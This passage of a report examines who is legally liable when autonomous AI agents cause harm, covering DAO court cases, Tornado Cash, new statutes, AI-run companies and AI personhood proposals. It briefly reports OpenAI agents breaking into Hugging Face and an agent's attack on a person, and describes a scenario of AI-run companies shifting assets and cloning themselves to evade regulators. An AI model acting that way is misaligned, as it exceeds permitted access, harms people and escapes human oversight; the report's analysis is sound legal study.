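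If the proposal is carelessly designed, companies could therefore create crumple zones deliberately. A company with ten thousand agents might pay a junior employee to be the responsible person for all of them. The employee would be a straw owner, someone named as responsible who lacks either real control over the agent or the means to pay. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since holding machines accountable can't serve justice in the same way. But she points out that "human error" usually means the operator's error, and hardly ever the designer's. Pasquale's demand to name creators as well as controllers and owners would help, as long as courts looked beyond the person who was easiest to identify.

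### Which person?

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to tell a suitable person from a straw owner. In 2018, in work that began with autonomous weapons, they set two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting or holding back. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects on the world, and to understand that others may justly blame them for those effects.

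The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but, for lack of training, thinks the weapon is better than it is. Neither the programmers nor the commander has both kinds of understanding, so the condition isn't met.

Traceability requires much less. The newsletter would be traceable again if it had a new owner, even one who never opened an issue. But it would still fail the tracing condition if that owner didn't know what the program did.

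The condition answers Matthias because it doesn't require control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. The operator of a learning machine can likewise be responsible for releasing it where its mistakes would hurt people. The condition also answers Elish because responsibility can pass to the people an operator depends on. Pilots should check their equipment, but they have to rely on engineers and inspectors, who may be at fault if they let the pilots down.

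The standard is demanding, though, because AI models surprise even their makers. Several companies may also contribute to one agent, and MJ Rathbun's operator kept switching between different companies' models. If the standard required a detailed understanding of everything the agent might do, probably nobody would meet it. A more realistic reading is that someone must understand roughly what kinds of harm the agent could do, how likely those harms are and who could stop it. If nobody does, that is a reason not to release the agent. It shouldn't be an excuse afterwards, because operators would then benefit from staying ignorant.

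Dean Ball has met people who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, and they would have trouble using Matthias's defence. They may have no control over what a swarm does in its third year, but only because they knowingly gave that control up. Its victims might still be unable to collect compensation from them, since even a rich person's savings might not cover the damage done by thousands of agents.

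## Who is liable today when nobody seems to be in charge?

People behind decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) have already argued in American courts that nobody was in charge, and judges have mostly rejected the argument. Where there was no company to sue, judges asked who had voted, invested or stood to share in the money, then applied partnership rules that long predate computers.

### When a token makes you a partner

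The bZx case began with a theft. bZx was a service for lending cryptocurrency and betting with borrowed cryptocurrency. Its founders, Kyle Kistner and Tom Bean, ran it through a company until August 2021, when they handed control to a DAO and dissolved the company. Kistner said on a public call that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be nothing they could really do, because "we've given it all to the community".

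Less than three months later, a bZx developer opened a Word document attached to an email. Software hidden in it gave a thief the developer's private key, which unlocked the funds on two of the three blockchains that bZx used. Users lost about $55 million. The DAO gave victims "debt tokens" that it would gradually buy back, but the victims estimated that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let much of the case go ahead.

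In California, two or more people who run a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they meant to be. Two friends who sell cakes at a market and split the takings have formed a partnership even if they never discussed it. If a cake poisons someone, the victim can collect the full damages from either friend, who must then try to recover a share from the other. Shareholders in a company, by contrast, normally risk only what they paid for their shares.

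bZx's token holders could vote on how to spend the treasury, and could vote to pay some of it to themselves. At this early stage, that was enough for the judge to treat anyone who held a token as a partner. The defendants protested that this would make every holder liable without limit for losses on the platform. The judge replied that the people behind bZx could have registered the DAO as a company with limited liability and had chosen not to. (Wyoming and Utah have passed special laws for DAOs, as JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions.)

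The DAO later renamed itself Ooki. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading in the United States, accused it of offering trades that only registered firms may offer and of not checking its customers' identities. To sue, the CFTC had to deliver the court papers, but Ooki had no office. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, the agency asked to deliver them through a help chat box and a discussion forum on Ooki's website, and the court agreed.

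Nobody defended Ooki DAO in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this a strategic decision and took the regulator's allegations as true. It didn't matter that Ooki had never registered as anything, because the law applied to any "person", a term that included associations. The judge ordered the website's removal and a penalty of $643,542. But Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* points out that the judgment made no member personally liable for paying it.

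Lido DAO is a much bigger business. It pools people's ether, uses it to earn the rewards Ethereum pays for checking transactions, and keeps a cut. In 2023 Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido, arguing that it should have registered the tokens as securities. One of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus, another lived on the Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts were unknown, so Samuels also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens.

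A company called Dolphin CL argued in court that Lido was only software and therefore could not be sued. The judge pointed out that, according to the complaint, Lido had a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Lido DAO's token holders also voted to appoint an entity to respond to the lawsuit, which suggests that Lido was more than software.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the claims against three of the four investor defendants to continue. Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development, Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million on tokens and promised to take part in governance, and Dragonfly had used its votes to sell itself more tokens. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens.

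The three cases draw the circle of responsible people differently. Suppose Mia holds 50 tokens in a DAO and has never voted.

| Case | Who belongs to the group | Does Mia? |
|---|---|---|
| bZx | Everyone who holds a token | Yes |
| Ooki | Holders who have voted, by the regulator's definition | Probably not |
| Lido | Holders with enough influence to help run the business, by Samuels's theory | Probably not |

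Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the regulator's reasoning that people join the group once they vote to affect an outcome. Under this definition, Mia would join by voting against an illegal plan but not by ignoring the vote. Cautious holders would therefore avoid the decisions where their caution is most needed. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* adds that it is unclear whether the court meant for voting to determine who is liable.

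None of these rulings followed a trial. In the bZx and Lido cases, the judges assumed for the moment that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and Ooki offered no defence. DL News reports a lawyer's view that the Lido decision sets no precedent. The latest step listed in Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* is a law firm's request in January 2025 to help lead the case. DAO members have reason to take the risk of liability seriously, but its exact size is not yet known.

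The law professor Usha Rodrigues anticipated much of this in *Law and the Blockchain* (2018). Rodrigues argued that courts cannot reach the code itself and can reach a blockchain business only through identifiable people who promote it. If those people stay anonymous, they have limited liability in practice even when the law treats them as partners. The bZx victims couldn't sue the unidentified thief, and Samuels sued firms whose support Lido had advertised on its website. People with a known address and money are likely defendants, whether or not they are the most to blame.

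### Code that nobody owns

Tornado Cash was a harder case, because its main contracts really ran without anyone in control. To hide where their ether came from, a user deposits a fixed amount, say 10 ether, into a contract that holds many identical deposits. Later, they use a secret code to withdraw 10 ether to a new address, and the blockchain doesn't show which deposit was theirs. This helps people who don't want an employer to see their savings, and it also helps thieves hide the source of stolen ether.

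The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it, which barred Americans from dealing with it. Six users challenged the decision, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law allows the government to block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that an owner can stop others from using it. In 2020, more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that removed everyone's power to change Tornado Cash's smart contracts, so nobody could stop anyone, including the North Koreans, from using them.

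The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change, so one with an upgrade key might still count as property. It also interprets a 1977 law, which Congress could update. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but this did not end the cases against the people who built the service.

In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, said in *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business* that more than $1 billion in criminal money had passed through Tornado Cash. The jury could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions evasion charges. Prosecutors want to retry him on both, according to The Block's *US prosecutors seek October 2026 retrial for Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm*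 (2026). The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the retrial is now set for 26 April 2027.

Storm has asked the judge to acquit him. In *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*, yyctrader reports that his lawyers argue that working on software that never takes custody of users' money was lawful, while prosecutors say he profited from money laundering. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, notes that his existing conviction carries up to five years in prison.

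A Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev had argued that the software ran by itself. The judges held that its makers were responsible for its operation because it ran as they had designed it. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody with an electronic tag to prepare his case.

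After 2020, neither man could have switched off the contracts, but they had helped build them and had chosen to give up that power. In that respect they resemble the drunk driver, though financial privacy, unlike drunk driving, has honest uses. A programmer who only published the code would have a much better defence than one who also ran a website for it and made money from the customers.

### Rules for automated decisions

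The DAO cases extend old rules to new software, but lawmakers have begun to write rules for automated systems. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting, which its trade law commission adopted in July 2024, is a template that countries can enact. Under it, between the parties to a contract, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way to decide whose action it is. That person can't disown the action merely because the result was unexpected.

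An optional provision protects people from obvious mistakes. Suppose a fault causes a program that sells subscriptions to offer a year's issues for two cents. The seller could refuse to honour the price if they couldn't reasonably have expected the offer and the buyer knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit over harm by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. They can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was partly at fault.

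The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and harmed them, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless. If the maker is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer or the maker's representative. If they can't find either, they can ask the seller to name a responsible supplier, and the seller becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month.

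The directive also helps when harm is hard to trace to a particular decision, a problem that naming a responsible person doesn't solve. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, that if a person gives a task to an agent, which divides it among thousands of others, nobody can easily work out afterwards which decision caused the harm. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

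In October 2026, the UK's data protection regulator took a position similar to AB 316's, saying that an agent's autonomy is no excuse. British law places the main duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal information, and they keep those duties after handing the work to an agent.

### The newsletter, with and without an owner

Suppose Ruth owns the newsletter that ruined the local shop. The shopkeeper's best claim is defamation. If both live in California, AB 316 prevents Ruth from blaming the program's autonomy. The shopkeeper would usually still have to show that Ruth was careless, which shouldn't be too hard if she never looked at an issue or checked how often the program got things wrong.

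Ruth's liability depends largely on whether her program wrote the story. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) distinguishes carriers from publishers. Carriers, such as phone companies, aren't liable for what people say on their lines, while publishers, such as newspapers, choose their words and are liable for them. He reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the argument that users could check the answers themselves. If Ruth's program wrote its own summary, she probably counts as a publisher too. If it only forwarded another site's article, she might be protected by a 1996 federal law that covers people who pass on what others write online.

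The other rules help the shopkeeper less. The UN model law covers contracts, so it would hold Ruth to a price her program charged a subscriber, but the shopkeeper never made a contract with her. The EU directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost trade, and it doesn't treat the content of a news story as a product. The shopkeeper might use British data protection law to get a false statement about herself corrected, though exemptions for journalism could prevent this. That law generally wouldn't cover a story that named only her limited company.

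An ordinary negligence claim would also be difficult. The judge in the bZx case noted that California law generally doesn't let people recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness. The bZx victims were an exception because they were customers and the service had promised them security. The shopkeeper was never the newsletter's customer and received no such promise.

Now suppose that nobody knows who owns the newsletter. AB 316 bars a defence, but there is no known defendant to raise it. The UN model law attributes the system's actions to the person who uses it, but doesn't help identify that person. Partnership law requires at least two co-owners, and there is no sign of even one. The EU directive allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims who can't find anyone liable, and it doesn't cover the shopkeeper's kind of loss.

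Losing the record of ownership doesn't cancel anyone's liability, though. If Ruth were found, the shopkeeper could still sue her. In several of the cases in this report, the liable person can't be found either, and a stricter liability rule would not fix that.

| Situation | Does the law provide a claim? | Can the victim find someone to answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter writes a false story, Ruth is known | Yes, if she was careless | Yes |
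| Same story, nobody knows the owner | Yes, against the owner | No |
| MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh | Possibly, if it contained false statements of fact | No, the operator is anonymous |
| bZx theft | Yes, on the facts alleged | Some of the partners, but not the thief |
| Shopkeeper's lost trade under the EU directive | No | Makes no difference |

A "no" in the middle column marks a gap in the law, which a legislature could close by covering more kinds of loss, while a "no" in the last column means that no one was found. Tornado Cash exposed a different kind of gap, because the government knew who had built the contracts but had no power to block the contracts themselves.

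The case is harder if Ruth dies and the newsletter runs for five more years. Her heirs might own it without knowing it exists. A court could perhaps hold them responsible for it once they found out, but could hardly call them careless for a story published before then. Even after finding the owners, the shopkeeper would not have much of a claim.

Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain would similarly sort AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They borrow from medieval English law on animals. They call a low-risk system with a clear owner a Pomeranian and a dangerous one a pit bull. Low-risk systems without owners are foxes, which people mostly tolerated, and dangerous ones are wolves, which people hunted.

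Ruth's newsletter counts as a Pomeranian, but without her it becomes a fox. Tolerating foxes may be sensible for society, since most issues of the newsletter do no harm, but it leaves the ruined shopkeeper to bear the loss alone. The categories are also easy to misapply. Farrar uses the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to illustrate a wolf, but the agents were an escaped pit bull, because OpenAI owned them, could shut them down and is now facing a lawsuit.

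### Do the companies that make the models get off too lightly?

If nobody can find the newsletter's owner, the shopkeeper may still be able to find the company whose AI model wrote the story. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) argues that there are essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the companies that develop models. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. In earlier work, Weil favoured strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. He also wanted extra damages when a small accident shows that a company had risked a disaster too large to pay for.

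A developer might currently escape liability. AB 316 prevents it from blaming the model's autonomy, but it can still argue that it took reasonable care and that the newsletter's owner should have checked the stories. Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective component, such as a model, can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. But the directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a victim of a program that runs on a freely downloaded model may have no developer to claim from.

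Strict liability would be easier to justify for some harms than for others. A developer can test whether its model breaks into computers, restrict who uses it and watch for misuse. It knows far more about those dangers than the potential victims do, and making it pay for the damage would give it a reason to spend more on prevention. It can do much less about one false sentence in a newsletter it has never heard of. If it had to pay for every such mistake, it might refuse to serve small publishers, including those who check their stories.

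## Could a program own itself, or answer for itself in law?

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI has legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts and go to court. For now, then, the newsletter can't own itself and the shopkeeper can't sue the program directly, though perhaps the law could allow either when nobody can find the newsletter's owner. Companies do have legal personhood, and a program can run a company.

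### A company with nobody in it

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues in *Autonomous Organizations* that software can already do most of what a legal person can by "inhabiting" a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC is a common American form of business that shields its owners, called members, from its debts and lets them write most of its internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement. *Human Indignity* (2018) calls such plans loopholes because they need no new law and no judge's consent.

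Suppose Ruth wants her newsletter to outlive her. Under a plan that Bayern first published in 2014, she would:

1. found an LLC with herself as its only member;
2. sign an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the newsletter program decides;
3. give the company the program, the mailing list and the $1,100 reserve;
4. resign, which leaves a company with no members.

The company would then own the program, and the program would direct the company. In practice, the newsletter would own itself.

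US law plainly allows most of this. Every state lets one person found an LLC, and Ruth can give it her property. An operating agreement can settle almost any question about how the company runs, and Bayern sees little practical difference between rules a lawyer writes into it and rules a programmer writes in code. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, as long as it is in a physical state that a court can verify, so that people can establish what it decided.

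It is doubtful whether the LLC would survive Ruth's resignation, because a model statute that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC once it has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. If a court disagreed, Ruth could found two companies, make each one the only member of the other and resign from both. Each company would then always have a member, even though no human belonged to either.

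Bayern thinks this would be useful because it lets people make commitments they can't go back on. A philanthropist could leave money to a program that awards grants by fixed criteria, without worrying about corrupt or incompetent staff. A publisher could hand the licensing of its books to an independent program, and its authors would know the publisher wasn't influencing the decisions. Trusts already do something similar. Americans can't leave money to a cat, but they can leave it to a trustee with instructions for the cat's care. Bayern regards those instructions as an algorithm that people carry out.

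He also thinks it would be fairly safe. The software would gain only the ordinary powers of private law, such as owning property and suing, but not the right to vote or marry. If malicious AI takes over the world, he writes, it's "unlikely to do it by buying houses". He admits that large numbers of such organisations would put pressure on existing law.

The shopkeeper would be slightly better off with Ruth's company than with a newsletter that had no known owner. She could sue the company by name and, if she won, collect up to $1,100. She couldn't collect from Ruth's savings unless she showed that Ruth herself had been careless in setting up the program.

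### What the critics say

Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepted that Bayern's plan would work and was alarmed by it. A program can already hold cryptocurrency and hire people online. A company also gives it an identity, so it can trade and build up wealth without anyone learning that no human is in charge. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no humans is the biggest advantage because a human boss can go to prison and a human accomplice can inform on the others.

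He also thought that no single government could stop them. Programs can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. Governments compete for registrations, companies can quickly move between jurisdictions, and American states often don't know who controls the companies they register. Bayern's joke about houses doesn't answer this worry, because a bank account would be useful to an agent that launders money, even if the agent never tries to conquer anyone.

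Some legal structures already come close to having no owner. OpenGlobalRights' *Orphan structures* describes a growing market in trusts that have no beneficiary and exist only for some purpose, which the trust documents often don't define. The British Virgin Islands, Delaware and New Hampshire are among the places that promote them. Investigators who look for the person who ultimately benefits find nobody. But a trust still has a trustee who can receive a subpoena, while Ruth's company would have no such person.

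The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubted that the plan would work. In an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Scherer (2016) had noted that societies gave corporations rights because they expected economic and social benefits. In a 2018 law review article, he argued that existing LLC laws don't give software the equivalent of personhood. The wording of the statutes gives this argument some support, since an operating agreement is an agreement among members, and the 90-day rule makes most sense as time to find a new member or close the company.

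Scherer is probably right about how most judges would react to Ruth's company. LoPucki's worry would remain, though, because a founder needs only one jurisdiction to accept the plan.

### Companies designed for software

Some lawmakers have since created company forms for DAOs. Martina Cerna, in *Back to Quo Warranto*, mentions those in Wyoming and Vermont, and the Marshall Islands has one too. Registering a DAO this way should protect a token holder like Mia from the unlimited liability that bZx's holders faced. Delaware and Argentina are now considering allowing companies run by AI agents.

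| Company | Can it do without human owners? | Whom can an outsider contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayern's memberless LLC | Yes, if his reading is right | A registered agent |
| Wyoming DAO company | Yes, since a member can be another company | A registered agent in the state |
| Marshall Islands DAO company | Yes | A registered agent in the islands, which also ask who holds a quarter or more of the votes |
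| Delaware's proposed AI company | Yes, since its one member can be a company | That member |
| Argentina's proposed non-human corporation | Yes, since shareholders are optional | A human representative |

A registered agent is a person or firm that accepts court papers for a company. Requiring one solves the regulator's problem with Ooki DAO, which had no office to deliver papers to. But many registered agents accept papers for thousands of companies, and they have no say in what those companies do and aren't responsible for it.

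Wyoming's 2021 law added a more useful condition, accepting a DAO only if its smart contracts could still be changed. This would have excluded Tornado Cash's contracts. According to Cerna, Malta instead registers the technology itself, much as countries register cars or firearms, without making it a legal person.

Delaware's proposal goes furthest in giving an AI agent formal authority. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) introduces the proposal with a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna has set prices, managed stock and hired staff since April 2026. Under Delaware's draft, an agent like Luna could be the legally recognised manager of an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in a state-supervised test. The company could own property, take on obligations and be sued in its own name, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026).

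The Delaware official who would run the test wrote the plan with John Nay, whose company, Norm Ai, is developing the technology. Nay had earlier co-written an article in *Science* arguing that several states' laws already do not clearly stop an AI from running a company.

Each Delaware company would have one member, either a human or another company. Unless the final law prevents it, that other company could also have an AI manager, so an outsider might have to trace a long chain of companies to reach a person. Delaware's freedom of information law would also not cover many of the records that these companies give to regulators under the draft. By 19 November nobody had introduced the bill in the state's General Assembly, but James Comer, who chairs a committee of the US House of Representatives, had already written to Delaware's governor to demand documents about it, according to TechSpot's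 *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

Argentina's bill would still require humans in AI-run companies, although President Javier Milei's government promoted it as a way for companies to operate with nobody in charge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that even the most autonomous version needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. If the promoter's liability covers only those obligations, it won't help someone the company harms five years later.

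Cerna wants a stricter rule. Every DAO would have to be under the meaningful control of identified human beings, not companies, and its code would have to respond automatically to certain events, such as a court ruling against it. Cerna concedes that registry staff would then have to check each DAO's code, and doubts that anyone can write code that reliably follows the law. Code also has to get its facts from somebody, a problem Buterin noticed in 2013. Whoever reports court rulings to the DAO could shut it down with a forged one.

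She asks for so much because closing a company doesn't necessarily stop its software. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run companies pose no off-switch problem, because a government can dissolve any company it has created. Dissolution would end the company's power to sue or sign contracts. But if Delaware dissolved Ruth's company, which has no members, the program would be left without an owner and still running. The server would keep sending out issues until the host switched it off, and subscribers' payments could still reach the wallet.

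### Letting the program answer for itself

Other scholars would make the program itself answerable. In 1992 Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee. He imagined a program that first helps a human trustee invest a trust's money and make payments, and eventually does all the work. Someone then proposes dropping the human trustee to save the fee. One objection is that a trustee who breaks the rules must make good the loss, and a program may own nothing. Solum answered that the program could be insured. He gave more weight to the objection that a trustee has to exercise judgment when something happens that the trust's terms don't cover.

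*Tool or Colleague?* places Solum among the theorists who cite a 1972 argument for giving legal rights to trees and rivers. Samir Chopra and Laurence White start their argument from corporations instead. They think refusing personhood to autonomous agents might one day be only a "chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us". But corporations act through people, as Rajagopalan pointed out, so they are a weak precedent for an ownerless agent.

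In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have made them responsible for making good any damage they caused. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the aim was to ensure that someone could compensate victims when nobody could trace the harm to a particular human's fault. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The same paper cites a 2021 survey of US court decisions that found little support for extending this kind of personhood.

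Maritime law offers a different model. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, points out that courts can arrest a ship. Ships can do enormous damage, and their owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the victim can sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear to defend it and pay, the court sells the ship or its cargo and gives the victim the money.

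Leibo and colleagues would take a similar approach to an agent that has outlived its owner. A court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could own property and face penalties without being conscious or having a vote. It would need a stable address where people could reach it, perhaps through registration or a cryptographic identity.

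This fits the newsletter better than electronic personhood does, because it starts from what a victim can seize. The mailing list and subscription income might be worth something to a buyer. But a court can arrest a ship because there is only one ship and it is in the court's harbour. The newsletter's key may be in an enclave that nobody can open, and there may be copies on servers in other countries. The court would have to rely on hosting companies and issuers of digital dollars, and it could already send orders to those companies without calling the program a person.

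Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want rights for AI for another reason: to keep the peace between people and powerful AI systems with goals of their own. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) summarises their proposal as economic rights like those of corporations, which can own property, make contracts and sue. Their argument rests on game theory, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that people and an AI system each get 3 points if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1 point instead of 3.

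Now suppose that property and contract rights let the two sides trade, which raises the value of peace to 6 points each. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 4, so neither side gains by it. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack too, because it gets 1 point instead of 0. So the rights help only if each side trusts the other to respect them, and an AI system has little reason to trust courts that people can abolish. The argument also concerns systems strong enough to threaten humanity, so it doesn't directly help the shopkeeper, although an agent that owned property would at least have something to lose in a lawsuit.

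### Deposits and insurance

A program that was a legal person but had no money could not pay damages. The law could therefore require it to buy insurance or to put down a deposit that it would forfeit if it did harm.

A deposit may cost too much for a small agent. With 200 subscribers, the newsletter gains $90 a month. Even if it put its whole $1,100 reserve towards a $10,000 deposit, it would need more than eight years to save the rest. Insurance would be easier to afford, since a yearly premium of about $500, as in the earlier example of the $300 safeguard, would take less than half of the newsletter's yearly gain of $1,080.

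An insurer could also take over part of the responsible person's job. It would have a known address and plenty of money, and it could refuse to cover a program that never checks its stories. If hosts accepted only insured agents, a refusal to cover the newsletter's program would take the newsletter offline. But the insurer couldn't print a correction. Somebody also has to sign the policy, and an ownerless program can't do that until the law lets it make contracts.

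Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank identifies two further problems in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). One is that AI companies cost almost nothing to create. Suppose the law requires each company to hold $1,000 for every agent it runs. A company with 100 agents holds $100,000 and can easily pay a victim who loses $10,000. If its owner splits it into 100 companies with one agent each, they still hold $100,000 in total, but the victim can collect only $1,000.

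Zucca's other problem is that many agents run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of doing $10,000 of harm in a year. If they fail independently, about 50 do harm, and premiums of $500 each cover the roughly $500,000 in losses. If instead a shared defect makes them all fail in one year out of twenty, the average annual loss is the same, but the bad year costs $10 million, and that year's premiums cover only a twentieth of it. A large insurer might cope by building up reserves in the good years, unless the bad year came before it had saved enough.

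Zucca concludes that the incentive on the model's developer matters most. Under current rules, the developer bears only a small part of the harm that the model's defects cause. This is an argument for Weil's proposal to put more liability on AI companies, and it makes deposits from individual agents look less important.

### A shield for the people behind it

Joanna Bryson, who helped write the British rules for robots, argued against electronic persons in 2017 with two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They feared that people would use a robot with legal personhood as a shield against liability. Someone who wanted to do something risky could have a robot do it, and the victim could then sue only the robot. They also doubted that anyone could or should design a machine that legal penalties would affect the way they affect people.

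One of their examples is the International Tin Council, an organisation with its own legal personality that governments set up to keep the price of tin steady. It ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, which had plenty of money, but in 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that the states didn't have to pay. The creditors knew who the members were, but they lost because the law treated the council as a legal person separate from its members.

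Salib and Goldstein have since partly met this objection. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), written with Yonathan Arbel, they propose "A-corps", companies that AI agents would run but humans would own. One company could represent a single agent or a whole swarm, so victims would deal with a few lasting companies instead of hundreds of short-lived programs. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. But courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if the company had too little capital, mixed its money with theirs or was used to hide fraud. Salib, Goldstein and Arbel urge judges to do this readily.

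That would help against Zucca's owner with 100 tiny companies, though a victim who had lost $10,000 might not want to pay a lawyer to prove the case. It would do little against a company like Ruth's, because a court that pierced its veil would find no person behind it. An A-corp is therefore answerable because it keeps human owners, and the company form mainly makes those owners easier to find.

At least four American states, including Idaho and Utah, have ruled out legal personhood for AI, according to *The Rights Monster*, a paper published in December 2026. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that a sponsor of the Idaho law said it protects human rights and individual accountability. She also wanted to avoid the confusion of giving machines the same standing as humans or corporations. These laws would block electronic persons, but they do much less against a company run by software,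 because the company is the legal person.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, are most worried about this gap. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They call companies without humans "machine corporations", or M-corps. In their main scenario, as Markovic (2026) describes it in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator goes after one of them, the group challenges the case in court, moves that company's assets to other members and founds new companies to hold them.

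People already do this with shell companies, but they have to pay lawyers and find directors, and somebody may go to prison. An M-corp risks only a fine or dissolution, so it can break any rule when the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. If it has copies elsewhere, even dissolution does it little harm.

Hoel and Aguirre also think that prosecutors would struggle to prove what an M-corp intended, because the evidence would be spread over millions or even billions of documents recording its reasoning. This argument is less convincing, because prosecutors could use AI to search the documents, and few human defendants leave any written record of their thoughts. OpenAI's agents left such a record, and it provided some of the best evidence about the Hugging Face break-in. Proving intent would be harder if nobody kept the records, or if agents reasoned in a form that people can't read, which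 Hoel and Aguirre want to ban.

Hoel adds a political argument in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026). Over the centuries, American companies have gained many of the rights that people have, including the right to spend money to influence elections, and an AI that runs a company could use them all. He expects agents to use these rights to campaign for more. It is hard to say how far that would go, because legislatures can limit what companies may do, but companies have long succeeded in persuading them not to.

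The paper's remedy is close to Cerna's. Every company that a jurisdiction charters or lets in would need at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for its actions. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they don't know how far one country could impose this on companies formed in another. They also have no way yet to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Without one, each of the thousands of companies in their scenario could satisfy the rule by paying a straw owner a small monthly fee.

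## How could an agent be tied to a person in practice?

Hoel and Aguirre want an identifiable human behind every company, but someone who deals only with the company's software also needs a way to trace an agent's action to the person responsible for it. No finished system does this yet, though engineers have designed most of the parts, based largely on the technology that lets people log in to websites.

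### One purchase, from login to courtroom

Suppose Ruth's newsletter program wants a photo of the high street for its story about the local shop, and buys one for $15 from an online picture library. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how such a purchase could carry a link back to Ruth. They build on two common standards. OAuth lets a calendar app read your airline bookings without knowing your airline password, and OpenID Connect lets you log in to one site with an account from another. With a court added at the end, the purchase would go like this:

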